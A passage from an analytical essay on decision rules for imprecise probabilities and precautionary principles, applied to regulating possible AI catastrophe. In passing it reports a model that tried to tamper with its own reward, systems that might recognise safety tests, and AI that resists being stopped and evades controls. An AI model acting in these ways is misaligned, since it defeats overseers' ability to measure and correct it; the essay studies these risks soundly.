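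Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, call the rule arguably too conservative because it concentrates on the worst case. They mention a more moderate rule, which resembles one that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed and gives some weight to the best case too:

V(f) = w × lowest expected utility + (1 − w) × highest expected utility

In the AI example, this rule says to take the precaution if:

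w × 4.3 + (1 − w) × 0.69 > 2

This rule favors taking the precaution when w, the weight on the worst case, is more than about 0.36. It produces the common choices about the urn only if w is more than one-half. So anyone who makes those choices because they follow this rule, and uses the same weight for AI, should take the precaution.

Ellsberg suggested combining the worst case with the best estimate:

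V(f) = c × best estimate of expected utility + (1 − c) × lowest expected utility

The number c is the person's confidence in their best estimate. If c is one-quarter and winning is worth 6, the four bets in the table score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which again gives the common choices. If the person becomes more confident after drawing a few sample balls, the scores within each pair move closer together. In the AI example, taking the precaution is the better choice under this rule unless c is above about 81%.

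One could object that this counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg imagines the reply that the person's best guess might change almost hourly with their mood, while their judgement of the worst reasonable expectation might be much steadier. This reply seems to fit Carlsmith, whose central estimate of AI risk moves between 1% and 10% in roughly this way, although his upper estimate may be no steadier.

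### Measuring aversion to unknown odds

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give a weight to every probability in the range instead of picking out the extremes:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

It is easiest to read this from the inside. If π is the correct probability, the option has an expected utility of E_π[u(f)]. The function φ adjusts this number to reflect the person's attitude to unknown odds. The weights μ represent how plausible the person finds each π, and E_μ uses them to average the adjusted numbers. If φ is a straight line, the model gives the same answers as ordinary expected utility. If φ curves downwards, a bad expectation lowers the total by more than an equally plausible good one raises it. For someone whose aversion is constant, the adjustment is:

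φ(x) = −(1/α) × e^(−αx)

The coefficient α measures how strongly the person dislikes not knowing the odds.

To apply this to AI, suppose for simplicity that the only possible credences in the strong kind are 40%, with a weight of 4/19, and 2%, with a weight of 15/19. The average credence is still 10% and the average loss is still 1.45 units. We can then calculate the certain loss that would be exactly as bad as going ahead:

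| α | Equivalent certain loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.70 |
| 0.4 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 2.84 |
| 10 | 4.14 |

The precaution costs 2 units, so the decision changes when α is just above 0.4. As α grows without limit, the equivalent loss approaches 4.3, the figure that maxmin expected utility uses.

The weights matter at least as much as α. If the two credences had equal weights, the average loss would be about 2.5 units, and even someone with no aversion to unknown odds would take the precaution. The model therefore requires a probability for each probability, and people who lack the evidence to choose between 2% and 40% may also lack the evidence to choose between weights of 4/19 and one-half.

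### Leaving the choice open, and adjusting to the stakes

The most permissive rule is called maximality. As a forum post, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, explains it, you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in your set:

f is better than g if E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in C

Under maximality, you may choose any option unless another is better at every probability in the range. Going ahead is better than taking the precaution if the loss is 0.69 units and worse if it is 4.3, so you may choose either.

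This differs from a tie, because even a tiny improvement to one of two equally good options should make it the better choice. Here, if the price of the precaution fell from 2 units to 1, maximality would still permit both options. It would require the precaution only if the price fell below 0.69, and forbid it only if the price rose above 4.3. Between those prices the rule recommends neither option over the other, which may be disappointing, but its defenders would say that the evidence supports nothing stronger.

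We also want more evidence when we have more to lose. Ellsberg's imaginary defender says of his best judgement, "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies", but wants to know more when the stakes are important. The decision theorist Brian Hill has turned a similar idea into a formal rule. A person has nested sets of probabilities, in which the narrow sets represent beliefs they hold with little confidence and the wide ones only what they are very sure of. The higher the stakes, the wider the set they should use.

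Suppose you think the probability of the strong kind of AI is between 5% and 15%, but are really confident only that it is between 2% and 40%. Consider a decision at one-hundredth of the scale, where a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1 unit and the precaution a loss of 0.02. If you use the narrow range, the worst expected loss without the precaution is about 0.019 units, so under maxmin expected utility you would go ahead without it. In the full-sized decision, you would use the wide range and take the precaution. Under ordinary expected utility, you would make the same choice in both decisions, because every loss in one is a hundred times the corresponding loss in the other.

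Hill's rule therefore needs a way to decide which choices to assess together. Otherwise, an organisation could divide the large decision into a hundred small ones, go ahead with each, and accept a total risk that it would have refused if it had considered them all at once.

### Who chooses the range

Under maxmin expected utility, the choice in the AI example depends only on the highest credence in the strong kind. If that credence is above 16%, the rule favors taking the precaution, and if it is below 15%, going ahead. It makes no difference whether one expert or a thousand gave the highest estimate. Anyone who can add an extreme estimate to the set, or keep one out, can therefore control the decision.

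Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set of probabilities from a person's choices, so the set could be wide because the person has little evidence or because they are very cautious. The theorem doesn't require the set to contain every probability that the evidence does not rule out, though we could add that requirement. Klibanoff and colleagues object that the rule mixes evidence with caution. Suppose one regulator uses a range of 2% to 40% and another uses 2% to 14%. They might have read different studies, or read the same ones and differ only in temperament. More research could bring them together in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

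The smooth model is supposed to solve this problem by representing information with μ and attitude with φ. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, uses thought experiments similar to Ellsberg's to dispute that the model separates the two. Even if it does, a regulator who wanted a certain result could choose the weights or α to get it. The model's advantage is that other people can see which of these numbers they disagree with.

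### A precaution with its own worst case

So far, we have assumed that the precaution's cost is known. But restricting AI development might let less careful developers take the lead, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Suppose the precaution has a 0% to 3% chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. Its expected cost is then between 2 and 5 units.

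Under maxmin expected utility, going ahead is now the better choice, because its worst expected loss is 4.3 units and the precaution's is 5. The Hurwicz rule gives the same result whatever weight it puts on the worst case, because the precaution is now worse at both ends of the range. Maximality still permits either choice. So maxmin doesn't always favour precautions. Critics of a precaution can reverse the maxmin result by arguing that the precaution *might* have a 3% chance of disaster, even if they think a much smaller chance is more likely.

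Ellsberg noticed that his rule tends to favour whatever people are already doing, because they are used to its risks and think they understand them. He warned that they may be deceiving themselves. With AI, it is unclear which option the rule would favour. A company that releases a new system every few months may regard another release as ordinary business, while others see a system unlike any before it.

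Another difficulty is that maxmin can change its advice because of a loss that nobody can prevent. Suppose that the weak kind of AI would be unable to stop some future epidemic, which would cost 10 units whether or not anyone took the precaution. The chance of building the weak kind is between 60% and 98%, so the totals are:

| | If the chance of the strong kind is 2% | If it is 40% | Worst case |
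|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10.49 | 10.3 | 10.49 |
| Take the precaution | 11.8 | 8 | 11.8 |

Going ahead is now the better option under maxmin, although the epidemic adds the same amount to both options in each column. The precaution's worst case is now that the strong kind is unlikely, so the rule gives less weight to the danger the precaution was meant to prevent. This is the same violation of the sure-thing principle as in Ellsberg's urn, but it is harder to defend here. The epidemic makes no difference under ordinary expected utility or maximality, because both rules compare the two options under the same probability.

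### Elga's case for precise credences

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never need these rules, because their credences would always be precise. He begins with a case that seems to support using a range instead. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. If asked how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste, you might answer with a range, such as 10% to 80%.

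Elga then offers you two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other. You know in advance that both are coming, and you will learn nothing about H in between:

- **Bet A:** You lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B:** You win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

Suppose you are offered two bets on a hypothesis H. With bet A, you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. With bet B, you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees you $5, so it would be irrational to reject both and gain nothing. But if your credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Because each range includes negative values, a permissive rule such as maximality, applied to one bet at a time, lets you reject each of them.

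You could avoid this by always using the midpoint of the range, 45%. Elga replies that you would then value a $100 ticket on the toothpaste at exactly $45. If your evidence is too vague to support a precise probability, it is strange for it to support such a precise price.

Elga originally thought that maxmin expected utility had the same problem as the permissive rules. *Unsharp sharpness*, by Sahlin and Weirich, defended maxmin, and Elga conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A person who follows maxmin and thinks ahead will see that if they accept A, they will also accept B, because B turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If they reject A, they will reject B too and get nothing, so they accept both.

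The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes as an opponent, holds that imprecise credences "are the proper response to unspecific evidence". In his view, even someone with unlimited computing power would go beyond the evidence by settling on 54% for the toothpaste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce compares a person's state of belief to a committee whose members each have a precise credence that fits the evidence. Joyce attributes the comparison to Elga.

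Committee members whose credence in H is below 40% want to accept only bet A, those above 60% want to accept only bet B, and those in between want to accept both. Nobody wants to reject both. If the committee compares whole plans instead of voting on each bet separately, even maximality forbids rejecting both, because accepting both is better by $5 on every member's view. Imprecise credences cause trouble only when you forget what you did at the first bet while deciding on the second.

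Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and they are willing to defend rules that permit rejecting both bets. Sarah Moss goes further in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), arguing that cases like Elga's are evidence for imprecise credences once we account for how complex our intuitions about rational decisions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a bad decision rule would not prove that imprecise credences are wrong. People who cannot rank two goods, for reasons unrelated to probability, face similar trouble over a series of choices, but few would conclude that all goods must be comparable.

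Elga's view would also leave much of the disagreement about AI unresolved. He says only that each rational person must have a precise credence, not that everyone with the same evidence must have the same one. One person could have a 10% credence in the strong kind of AI and go ahead, while another could have a 20% credence and take the precaution. A government that had to listen to both would still face a range.

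### Keeping to a plan

Decisions about AI are likely to be spread over years, so a problem similar to the one with the two bets could arise in practice. Suppose the precaution requires paying 1 unit now and another next year, and does nothing unless both are paid. Maximality permits the first payment as part of a plan to make both. Next year, the choice is between paying 1 more unit and accepting an expected loss of 0.69 to 4.3. If this choice is considered alone, maximality permits either option, including stopping.

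Someone who pays once and then stops has lost 1 unit and gained no protection, so they would have done better to pay nothing, whatever the probability of catastrophe. A person with a precise credence and no new evidence would not do this. With a credence of 10%, they would never start paying, and with a credence of 20%, they would pay both years. Someone who follows maxmin, uses the same range both years and thinks ahead would also pay both years.

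Maximality avoids the waste if we apply it to whole plans and then keep to the plan we chose. That is easier for one person than for a country. One government might make the first payment and its successor refuse the second, though neither decision alone breaks the rule. If the first government thinks this is likely, it should either find a way to commit the money for both years or not make the first payment. Maximality also allows people to change their plans for a good reason, such as new evidence, although evidence can affect ranges in surprising ways.

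### Evidence that does not narrow the range

More evidence can widen a range of probabilities, although we usually expect it to reduce uncertainty. We update a range by updating every probability in it separately. A test result five times as likely with the strong kind of AI as with the weak kind turns the range of 2% to 40% into about 9% to 77%, as it did for the two advisers earlier. The expected loss from going ahead now ranges from 1.4 to 7.8 units. The test was informative, since both ends of the range moved up, but either choice is still permissible under maximality.

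Evidence in the other direction would settle the decision more easily. A result five times as likely with the *weak* kind would reduce the range to between 0.4% and 12%. The expected loss would then be at most 1.6 units, and going ahead would be the right choice under every rule considered here. The precaution would be the right choice under all of them only if a result were more than nine times as likely with the strong kind.

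Someone who starts with a range from 0% to 100% can never learn in this way. No evidence can change a credence of 0% or 100%, and every value in between still appears somewhere in the new range. Philosophers call this belief inertia. In the AI example, the expected loss would always range from 0.5 to 10 units, so maxmin would always require the precaution, even after years of reassuring tests.

The statistician Peter Walley accepts this as a consequence of starting with complete ignorance, but notes that starting with *nearly* complete ignorance can lead to reasonable results. Susanna Rinard argues that a range from 0% to 100% is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to discard the probabilities that made the actual evidence look extremely unlikely, though nobody has yet worked out exactly how. Whichever reply we accept, someone who chooses a very wide range out of humility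 may be unable to learn from evidence.

New evidence can also turn a precise probability into a range, an effect called dilation. In an example by Roger White, someone writes a claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You know nothing about the claim, and paint hides which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your credence in the claim ranges from 0% to 100%, so your credence in heads widens from 50% to the same range. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up. A safety test could have a similar effect if nobody knew whether passing it showed that a system was safe or that it had recognised the test.

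Dilation can lead people who follow maxmin expected utility to refuse free information. Suppose a bet on a coin wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth $2.50 on average, so you would take it. After you look, the worst expectation is a loss of $10, so you would refuse. If you know this in advance, under this rule you would pay up to $2.50 not to look. Elga mentions this kind of result in his errata, and it is a more serious problem for maxmin than the two bets were. A rule for dangerous technologies should not give people a reason to avoid learning about them.

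One answer to the puzzle about dilation is that the range leaves out part of what you believe. Seeing the claim and seeing its denial both give you a range from 0% to 100% for heads, but a committee member who is confident of the claim becomes confident of heads in the first case and of tails in the second. This makes the change in belief less mysterious, but it doesn't help someone who must decide by the worst expectation alone.

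### Defining the outcomes first

All of these rules start from a list of possible states of the world, a list of options, and a consequence for each option in each state. Ellsberg's urn provides these, because we know what black is and what each bet pays even if we don't know how many balls are black. The AI example provides them too, because it describes the strong and weak kinds of AI by what they do.

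If someone instead applies the rules to the word "goals" and treats Anna's and Ben's different figures as ranges, multiplying the lowest figures and then the highest gives a risk of between about 0.15% and 10%. Under maxmin, it would then be worth paying up to 10 units for a precaution that neither Anna nor Ben would buy for 2. The mistake is treating a range of meanings as a range of probabilities, and no aversion coefficient will correct it.

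The person has to replace the word with a question of fact before using any of the rules. Bradley and Drechsler argue that we can often turn other kinds of uncertainty into uncertainty about facts, but only by making that uncertainty more severe. This happens with Anna, who was certain that advanced AI would have goals as she uses the word. Once the question is which kind of AI people will build, the evidence supports only a range from 2% to 40%.

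Uncertainty about values has the same effect. The rules require a figure for how bad a catastrophe would be, which the example sets at 100 units. If "catastrophe" might include a future in which people are prosperous but powerless, someone might put the loss anywhere from 50 to 1,000 units. Combined with the range of probabilities, this gives an expected loss from going ahead of about 0.35 to 43 units. Maxmin would then call for giving up more than 40 units for the precaution, while maximality would permit refusing to give up even half a unit.

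## What precautionary principles require when the harm is poorly defined

Laws and treaties are more likely to contain a precautionary principle than to prescribe maxmin or maximality, which they hardly ever do. A precautionary principle calls for action against a grave possible harm before scientists have established it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that one motive for such rules is dissatisfaction with past decisions. Regulators often disregarded a danger because nobody had proved the causal link, as with asbestos and lung disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

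With asbestos, people knew what lung disease was and were unsure only about its cause. If a harm depends on whether AI systems will have "goals", people may not agree on what to look for.

### Damage, knowledge and remedy

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson found that the many versions of the principle share a structure. Each has a damage condition (which harms it covers), a knowledge condition (how much evidence of harm it needs) and a remedy:

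If an activity might cause damage D, and the evidence for this meets standard K, then take remedy R.

The two most quoted versions of the precautionary principle are Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, and the Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on in 1998. The philosophers Stephen Gardiner and Daniel Steel, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and a group led by the risk analyst Nassim Taleb have proposed others.

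| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
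| Gardiner | Unacceptable outcomes | Realistic threat, but no secure probabilities | Choose the option with the best worst case |
| Sunstein | Catastrophe | No probabilities available | Avoid the worst case, after considering what that would cost |
| Steel | Failure to meet a chosen safety target | The least demanding standard that keeps the rule consistent | The cheapest measure that the rule does not also forbid |
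| Taleb | Global, irreversible ruin | Suspicion of harm, unless safety is nearly certain | Do not go ahead |

The Rio version doesn't require any particular precaution. Sunstein considers such weak versions trivial, because everyone already accepts that a lack of absolute proof is no reason for inaction. Steel replies that they rule out some ways of making decisions. Cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, so a government that refused to act without such an analysis would do nothing when the probabilities were unavailable, and the Rio version forbids that. People have also often used the lack of proof to argue against regulation, so not everyone already complies.

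Applied to AI, a rule like Rio's would stop a government from setting the risk aside merely because the probabilities are unreliable. But the rule covers only cost-effective measures, so it would not require restrictions on AI if they increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim they would.

The Wingspread statement requires more. It says that people should take precautions and that the proponent of an activity must show it is safe. Critics have objected that nobody can prove safety with certainty, but the proponent is usually expected to meet a lower standard of proof. Putting the burden of proof on a company also gives it a reason to study its product, whereas a company whose product is presumed safe until proven otherwise may prefer not to study it.

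An unclear concept makes the burden of proof hard to assign. A developer who had to show that an AI system has no dangerous goals could succeed easily by using "goal" to mean perfect utility maximisation. A critic could make the task impossible by using it to mean any tendency to bring about an outcome. Regulators would have to choose a definition before they could judge whether the developer had failed.

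### Guarding against the worst case

Gardiner's version uses maximin, the rule that ranks options by their worst outcomes. He knows that this is usually far too cautious, so he adapts four conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Maximin is reasonable only if:

1. We have no secure knowledge of how likely the outcomes are.
2. We care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
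3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner thinks buying insurance fits these conditions. He also thinks people who disagree about precautions against climate change mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable.

The second condition is the hardest to meet for AI, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and wealth that advanced AI might bring. Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Extinction may be one, but it is less obvious that every borderline case of disempowerment is. The fourth condition raises a problem even before the second, because nobody can judge whether a threat is realistic without knowing what the threat is.

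A cautious person could also use minimax regret, which compares each result with the best result available in the same circumstances and minimises the largest shortfall. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how it can disagree with maximin. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The death of the lake has a value of −12, and the chemical's side effects on animals have a value of −5:

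| | The chemical would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, which is better than −17. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because that could leave you at most 5 worse off than doing nothing, if it harms the animals for no benefit, whereas doing nothing could leave you 7 worse off than saving the lake. So even people who agree on all the values can disagree about which option is the precaution. Hansson sides with maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

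The choice between maximin and minimax regret also matters for AI. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, maximin justifies paying up to 99 to prevent it, while minimax regret justifies paying only up to 50. Above 50, the regret of paying when no catastrophe would have happened exceeds the regret of not paying when one does.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb and his colleagues argued in 2014 that strict precaution should apply only to ruin, meaning harm that spreads everywhere and cannot be undone. Society can recover from a local disaster and learn from it, but it cannot recover from extinction. If each repetition of an activity has an independent probability *p* of causing ruin, then after *n* repetitions:

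P(ruin) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an activity has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each time, the cumulative chance is about 10% after 100 repetitions and 63% after 1,000. An activity that looks worthwhile each time can therefore be disastrous when repeated many times. Häggström gave the same warning about releases of AI models.

The result depends on *p* staying above some fixed level. If people learned enough from each repetition to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%. The formula is also no evidence that an activity can cause ruin. Taleb's group applied their argument to genetically modified crops, and critics could accept the mathematics while doubting that the crops could cause ruin.

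Without a knowledge condition, a rule against ruin would forbid every option. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a version that rules out any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. If crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe, as Häggström thinks, that version rules out crossing the street and probably staying at home too.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

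Sunstein argues that strong precautionary principles in general leave us paralysed. He means rules that require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Regulation carries risks too, so in his view these rules forbid both regulating and not regulating.

Defenders reply that hardly anyone proposes such a rule. Most versions apply only to serious harm, and the economist Alan Randall points out that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. These replies work well for asbestos, because no one feared that banning it would cause a catastrophe, but less well for AI, where some people fear catastrophe from unrestricted development and others fear it from restrictions.

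Steel deals with this problem by requiring proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a remedy must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly remedy that passes this test. To find a suitable version, Steel recommends first choosing a safety target and then the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent advice.

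In the earlier case, going ahead with AI has a 0.69% to 4.3% chance of catastrophe, and the precaution has a 0% to 3% chance of causing one. Expressed as a probability, the knowledge condition might forbid any option whose chance of catastrophe could be more than 1%. That forbids both options, as Sunstein says. Raising the limit to 3% forbids only going ahead, so the rule consistently recommends the precaution. A limit of 5% would forbid neither. By Steel's method, we should use 3%.

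Maxmin expected utility led to the opposite choice in this case because it counted the 2 units lost by taking the precaution. Steel's efficiency test compares the burdens of different precautions, but not whether the least burdensome one is worth taking. With only two options, his method also selects the one with the lower upper estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If critics persuaded us that the precaution might have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, no consistently applied limit would justify it. The method avoids paralysis, but its results depend as much as maxmin's on who sets the ends of the probability range.

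Peterson makes a more formal objection, which he presents as a proof that no serious version of the principle is compatible with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Suppose one medicine helps slightly fewer patients than another but is less likely to kill them. One of his conditions implies that some reduction in the risk of death would exactly compensate for the lost benefit, making the two medicines equally good. This contradicts the precautionary principle as he formulates it, under which the option less likely to be fatal is always strictly better.

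Randall answers that the proof assumes we can list the possible outcomes, rank them and compare their likelihoods, but people need the principle most when they can't do this. Thomas Boyer-Kassem, a philosopher of science, argues that the proof's treatment of uncertainty is not general enough, that some outcomes may be too different in kind for an exact compensation to exist, and that Peterson has not captured what the principle means.

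The last of these is the most convincing. Almost nobody wants even the smallest difference in the risk of death to override every benefit, and the Rio version explicitly specifies that measures should be cost-effective. Claiming that nothing can compensate for a fatal risk would be a poor way to defend the principle, since people accept a slightly higher risk of death whenever they drive to see a friend. Peterson's proof is a good reason to reject a principle that allows no trade-offs, but most of the versions in the table allow some.

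### How one unclear word affects all three parts

These replies assume that we know what we are trying to prevent. The damage condition is unclear if "existential catastrophe" might include a future in which people are prosperous but powerless. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, suggests another borderline case, in which competition with AI for resources leaves people alive and free but with unacceptably low wellbeing. She thinks this should also count as an existential threat.

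Broadening the damage condition can lead the rule to forbid some precautions as well as require others, because precautions can cause the broader harms too. Suppose the only way to stop everyone from building dangerous AI was permanent surveillance of everybody who owned a computer. The rule can recommend this surveillance if only extinction counts as damage, but may forbid it if a severe loss of human freedom also counts. Steel's consistency test could therefore give different results for two people who agree about all the facts.

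The evidence can also be unclear. The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence of goals under some definitions of "goal" and weaker evidence under others, so whether it meets a given standard depends on which claim it is meant to support.

When evidence is missing, toxicologists often take the dose found acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by 100 to estimate an acceptable dose for humans. This standard method allows for differences between animals and people, among other things, without claiming to know how large those differences are. It works because a dose is a quantity, so it can't be applied to "goal", which has no agreed scale.

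The remedy is unclear too if it uses the same word, as a law against AI systems with goals would.

### The Pfizer case

European judges have had to decide how speculative a danger can be before a precaution against it becomes arbitrary. In December 1998, the Council of the European Union withdrew permission to add four antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Doctors also used antibiotics of these types to treat people, and the Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to humans. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

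*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes mixed evidence. A Danish laboratory had warned that antibiotic resistance could be transferred to people, but conceded that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors were not yet using antibiotics of this class. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the Danish data did not justify a ban, and that a full risk assessment required figures for how much resistance moved from livestock to humans. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats, which the committee said added nothing new.

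In September 2002, the court upheld the ban. It ruled that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or have to wait until people were harmed. But they could not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They had to assess the risk scientifically, as thoroughly as the circumstances allowed. They could depart from their committee's opinion only if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard.

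The claim "Advanced AI will have goals and therefore seek power" would have trouble meeting this standard as it stands. If no one has said what would make the claim true, scientists can't tell which observations would support it, so they can't assess it. In Pfizer's case, by contrast, scientists didn't know the size of the risk, but they knew what resistance was, how to test bacteria for it and what it would mean for a patient.

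A more specific claim could meet the court's standard. Suppose regulators asked whether a certain type of AI system keeps working towards an outcome after people tell it to stop, and whether it gets around the controls meant to stop it. Researchers could test this, and positive results would be more than conjecture, even if nobody could calculate the probability of extinction. The court did not require a precise probability, and it allowed the Council to act although a full risk assessment was impossible.

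The ruling also separates two jobs that people tend to confuse when a concept is unclear. Scientists assess the danger, and a political authority decides what level of risk is acceptable to society. Segnana thinks this is right because scientists have no democratic mandate. By the same division, AI researchers should choose the reading of "goal" that best predicts dangerous behaviour, but they have no special authority to decide whether a prosperous but powerless humanity counts as a catastrophe, because that is a question about values.

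The court was deciding whether officials were *allowed* to take a precaution, and it gave them a lot of discretion. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* examines a different kind of case, in which challengers argue that EU measures are too weak and want the court to *make* officials act. According to the article, the court has used a quantitative threshold approach in these cases, which is legally appropriate but cannot do justice to the principle's true nature. An argument that depends on an undefined word would probably do worse in such a challenge than in defence of a ban that officials had already chosen.

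### Precaution as a reason to build different AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to AI systems that plan and act on their own. They argue that precaution is mandatory when a risk is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown, and they note that people have already applied the principle to dangerous biology research and to proposals for altering the climate.

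Two kinds of support have been offered for the knowledge condition. The first is that people have described scenarios in which humanity irreversibly loses control of AI, and nobody has proved them impossible. That standard is far too weak, because nobody has proved that Pascal's mugger lacks magic powers either. The second is actual evidence, including surveys in which many researchers gave a probability of more than 10% to catastrophic outcomes, and an AI developer's report that one of its models tried, unsuccessfully, to tamper with its own reward. Evidence of this kind could satisfy the ban on conjecture, though evidence of attempted cheating falls far short of evidence of a takeover.

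One proposed remedy is Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities instead of acting to achieve goals. It could help human researchers, or serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This is a more attractive precaution than a ban because people would keep many of the benefits of AI.

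Bengio and his colleagues define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, so "non-agentic" is at least as unclear as "goal". But much of their proposal doesn't depend on the word "non-agentic". They suggest limiting what a system knows, what actions it can take and how far ahead it can plan. They would also set the Scientist AI's training objective so that it doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. An inspector could check for these features without deciding whether the finished system had goals.

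Steel's consistency test still applies to the proposal by Bengio and colleagues. They foresee using the system to help build superintelligent AI more safely, among other uses. If this made superintelligence arrive sooner, or if someone used the system's scientific answers to design a weapon, the system could contribute to the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. That is no reason to reject the proposal, but its supporters need to compare these risks with the ones it would remove.

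### A legal duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. In their view, precaution is a general principle of international law and, combined with the human right to life, gives states a duty to regulate. They argue that leading AI experts are so worried that the threat meets the Rio standard of "serious or irreversible damage", and that disagreement among scientists does not justify waiting. They quote a remark about conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us", made by a diplomat from Vanuatu during the climate negotiations of 1991.

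For the knowledge condition, they cite a 2011 opinion on seabed mining from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal held that states must take precautions when the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". This is a sensible standard, since it requires more than a mere possibility of harm but less than proof.

Expert alarm is evidence of risk, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the experts are alarmed about. Druzin and his colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers agreed that AI systems could trigger a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some of these researchers may have been thinking of machines with goals of their own, and others of faulty software in a missile-warning system. Both are dangerous, so the difference hardly affects whether there is a duty to do something, but it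 does affect what the remedy should be. Better missile-warning software would do nothing about a system that was trying to escape human control.

The legal argument is also less settled than the conclusion suggests, as Druzin and colleagues partly acknowledge. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. Some scholars think it applies only to the environment. Several of the rulings Druzin and colleagues cite required fairly modest steps. One required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear plant. In another, the European Court of Human Rights found against Romania for failing to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public.

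Duties like these would be easier to extend to AI than a duty to ban it, because a state can require developers to study and report dangerous behaviour without first deciding which theory of goals is true.

### One release or all of them

Even a well-defined threshold needs a rule about what to count, because small risks add up over many releases. Vredenburgh argues that each release of an AI system could therefore be acceptable under a precautionary principle even though the whole series is not. The principle itself does not determine whether to assess one decision or all of them.

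She draws on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who adds that such thresholds are usually vague. If "a suitable likelihood of very serious harm" has no exact boundary, no single release seems to cross it. An unclear concept makes this problem worse, because AI systems may gradually become more goal-directed without there being any release at which everybody agrees that they have acquired goals.

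Vredenburgh expects politicians to think short-term, as they have with climate change, and is pessimistic that sophisticated reflection will lead them to ban powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues see more promise in a serious accident prompting a ban. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who deliberately kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using its victims as a means to an end. Accidents may also not provide a warning. Banks became more fragile for decades before the financial crisis, but they could survive shocks by borrowing from one another until they reached a tipping point.

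A regulator could solve much of the counting problem by setting a maximum total risk for a decade and subtracting the estimated risk of each release. The hundredth developer could not then argue that its system added almost nothing. The maximum would be somewhat arbitrary and the estimates would be disputed, but this is less dangerous than applying a new limit to each release without counting the earlier ones.

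### Treating apparent agents as real ones

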